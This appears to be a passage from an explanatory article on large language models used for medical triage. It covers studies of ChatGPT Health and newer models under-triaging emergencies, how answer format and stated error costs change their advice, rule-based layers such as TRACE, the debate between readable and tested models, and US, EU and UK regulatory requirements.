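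In the best-known result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Those responses covered only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a later test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice all 128 times. It also advised a doctor's visit in 65% of responses where the patient could safely have stayed at home.

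In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health often replied that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining to breathe, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The reassuring signs offset the dangerous ones, as they can in a compensatory score.

A red-flag rule might not have done better. The patient was taking 22 breaths a minute, with a pulse of 102 and an oxygen saturation of 93% to 94%. None of these readings crosses the single-sign limits of the Australian hospital described earlier, and together they score only 4 or 5 on NEWS2. Catching this case would have required a rule specific to asthma, such as sending anyone who still wheezes after repeated inhaler use to hospital.

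The diabetic scenario is better evidence for written rules. In one reply, the model said the results suggested "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still advised waiting a day or two for a doctor. Ketoacidosis always needs emergency care, so a single rule applied to the model's own finding would have corrected the advice.

Rules could also make warnings more consistent. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. In one scenario where the patient had a method in mind, the crisis-line alert appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 with them. A rule that shows the alert whenever someone mentions a method would do so regardless of test results, provided the model extracted the method correctly.

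### OpenAI's reply and tests of newer models

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A reviewer had raised a related concern in the published peer review of Ramaswamy and colleagues, pointing out that users don't normally make a chatbot choose a letter. The researchers accepted this as a limitation but thought vaguer messages from real patients were unlikely to improve the results.

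Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested how answer format affected five newer models. In their asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed a similar change, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

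The results were more mixed with the exact wording from the original study. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma and the diabetic case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 versions of the asthma case and 9 of the diabetic one. Across 17 scenarios, writing the messages as patients would and dropping the letters raised the models' accuracy only from 64% to 70%. The later study used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the free-text answers, including their own, and did not test ChatGPT Health.

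Auditors can check a fixed-letter answer much more easily than a paragraph of advice, but asking for the letter can change what the model recommends.

OpenAI has since updated its models. The company says its free default model now performs about as well as its most advanced ones on OpenAI's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

### Telling a model how bad a miss is

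A model can be good at telling which patients are sicker and still send too few of them to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that this explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. They asked several models to estimate the probability that each patient in the original study needed emergency care, and separately to recommend what the patient should do. From the two answers, they used the threshold formula given earlier to work out how much more heavily each model weighted a miss than a false alarm.

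They then told the models in plain words how to weigh the two errors, for example that a missed emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit.

All the models ranked the patients well, with areas under the curve of 0.95 to 0.99. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies without being told how to weigh misses against false alarms, and gave false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other cases. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with false alarms for about 10%. The researchers could not rerun it, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the small model it reportedly ran on. When they told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, it caught about 50% more emergencies.

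False alarms did not increase, even though lowering a threshold normally produces more of them. The instruction may also have made the model's recommendations more consistent with its estimates.

This method has limits. The Claude models moved in the right direction but by less than instructed, and the smallest models barely responded without step-by-step reasoning. The main analysis relies on the same two emergency scenarios as the original study. With textbook emergencies and borderline cases added, the improvement for GPT-5-mini fell to about 30%. Most models' probabilities were also inaccurate in absolute terms, so a hospital might do better to choose a cut-off using cases its own clinicians have reviewed.

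Specifying how much worse a miss is than a false alarm makes explicit a choice that danger-sign lists leave hidden. A list of limits, like the ward criteria tested in Portsmouth, doesn't show how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. A written number may be harder to defend, however. After a death, a lawyer could ask why the hospital had set its software to treat a missed emergency as only five times as bad as a wasted trip.

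### Patients referred too late

A triage system can also look safe because of how researchers count its errors. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever. Gabriel and Olawuyi both work for Iyawo Health, a Nigerian health AI company. Of the 200 patients, 100 needed immediate referral, 60 needed referral the same day, and 40 could be treated at the clinic.

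| Model | Emergencies not kept at the clinic | Emergencies referred immediately | Mild cases kept at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 23% | 95% |

None of the three models treated an emergency as a mild case, so a test that checked only for that error would give them all a perfect score. But Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, gave 77 of the 100 emergencies the less urgent referral. The cases included meningitis and cerebral malaria, which can kill within a day. England's first payment scheme for NEWS2 records had a similar gap, because it paid hospitals for recording a response however late it came.

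The best option depended on the penalty for each type of error. When Gabriel and Olawuyi set a very high penalty for missed emergencies, immediate referral for everyone outperformed all three models, but the model that delayed 77 emergencies ranked first when the penalty for unnecessary referrals was high.

### Finding red flags and combining them

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on conversations between triage nurses and patients. It measured agreement with the correct triage level using a kappa score that penalises large errors more than small ones. On 50 simulated conversations, three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. The models relied heavily on the patient's opening complaint, and removing later parts of the conversation hardly changed their answers.

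The models could still find red flags in those later parts. Two of them agreed on an average of 3.8 flags per patient at the most urgent level. The models mainly struggled to combine the findings, which a rule engine does for them. But the two models also agreed on an average of 1.8 flags per patient at the least urgent level. A rule that acts on any single flag would therefore probably send in many people with minor problems, so the rules need to take context into account.

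Neither design helps much when a patient leaves out the decisive fact. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who reports a headache but not that it peaked within seconds. The model gives her routine advice without prompting her for that detail. The paper, several of whose authors work for the company Atman Labs, also cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers cut the information to a fifth, the share of cases in which a model responded that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

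TRACE has the same weakness, because it applies its rules only to what the patient wrote or what Noora already knows. Noora trains its nurses to ask for missing details, but the software doesn't ask for them. A written list of danger signs could also be used as a list of questions, as it was on the tablets in Burkina Faso. Vstorm is developing a version of ALLMTS that asks for missing information.

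### Readable models or tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Developers often add a second, simpler model to explain an opaque model's decisions. Rudin argued that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if they always matched the opaque model, nobody would need it. She also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. With a readable model, people can also check for mistakes in the data and take account of facts the model leaves out.

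The philosopher Alex John London replied to this kind of argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked gave doctors good reason to use them, whereas plausible medical theories have often turned out to be wrong. London concluded that regulators should require careful testing for a specific use, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it meant using less accurate tools.

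The red flags for back pain support London's argument, since anyone can read them and most predict very little. TRACE partly supports Rudin's, because its rule engine made decisions traceable without a measurable loss of accuracy, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points. TRACE is also only partly readable, because an opaque language model still identifies the symptoms in each message.

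London's standard is also hard to meet. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found only 19 randomised trials that used real-world data. Few developers of opaque triage tools can yet offer the evidence that London would want in place of an explanation.

### What regulators require clinicians to be able to review

American law treats transparent and opaque software differently. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software. Developers can still sell opaque software, but they must meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for devices. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled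 devices, many of them opaque.

Readable rules may not be enough to exempt a triage tool from FDA device regulation. The FDA said in its 2022 guidance that the exemption does not cover software for time-critical decisions, because clinicians may have no time to review the reasoning. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation, but software for urgent decisions is still less likely to be exempt.

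The exemption also covers only advice to professionals. For a consumer chatbot, much depends on what the company says the product is for. A peer reviewer of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues noted that OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent assessment before sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used for emergency patient triage. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for overreliance and override it. These duties do not require the model's internal workings to be readable. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November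 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The UK's medical device regulations require manufacturers to show that their software is safe and performs as intended, but do not give clinicians a general right to see why it made a particular decision. Guidance that the UK regulator published with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2024 encourages developers to explain the basis of an output where they can. NHS safety standards also require developers and hospitals to keep a record of a system's hazards and how they control them, which an auditor can inspect even if nobody can interpret how the model works.

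### What a rule layer adds

Software reduces the need for rules that are easy to teach. Nurses don't have to memorise TRACE's 231 rules, and an opaque model wouldn't require memorisation either. Simplicity matters more to the clinicians who maintain the rules. They can read and correct a rule about fever in pregnancy without an engineer's help, which they can't do with a model's internal workings.

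An accurate opaque model could match much of what a rule layer offers for audit. An auditor checking how often a system misses emergencies, or whether nurses responded to its flags in time, needs the messages, decisions, times and patient outcomes, which any system can store. The rule layer helps when someone wants to know why a particular patient's message was not flagged. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but those may not be the reasons it produced that answer.

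In a legal dispute, a clinic with a rule layer could show that its clinicians had approved a rule and that the software applied it. A clinic with an opaque model could present its test results, which would probably be more persuasive than clinicians' approval of untested rules. Mock jurors sometimes judged a radiologist who overrode an AI warning more leniently when they knew the AI's false-alarm rate, which a clinic can report for an opaque system as well as a readable one.

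A traceable decision can also help a patient's legal case. If the woman with a blood pressure of 167 had been harmed, TRACE's record would have shown that the software identified severe hypertension in a pregnant patient and that the clinic's own rules did not treat it as an emergency. An opaque model would have left her lawyer with much less evidence.
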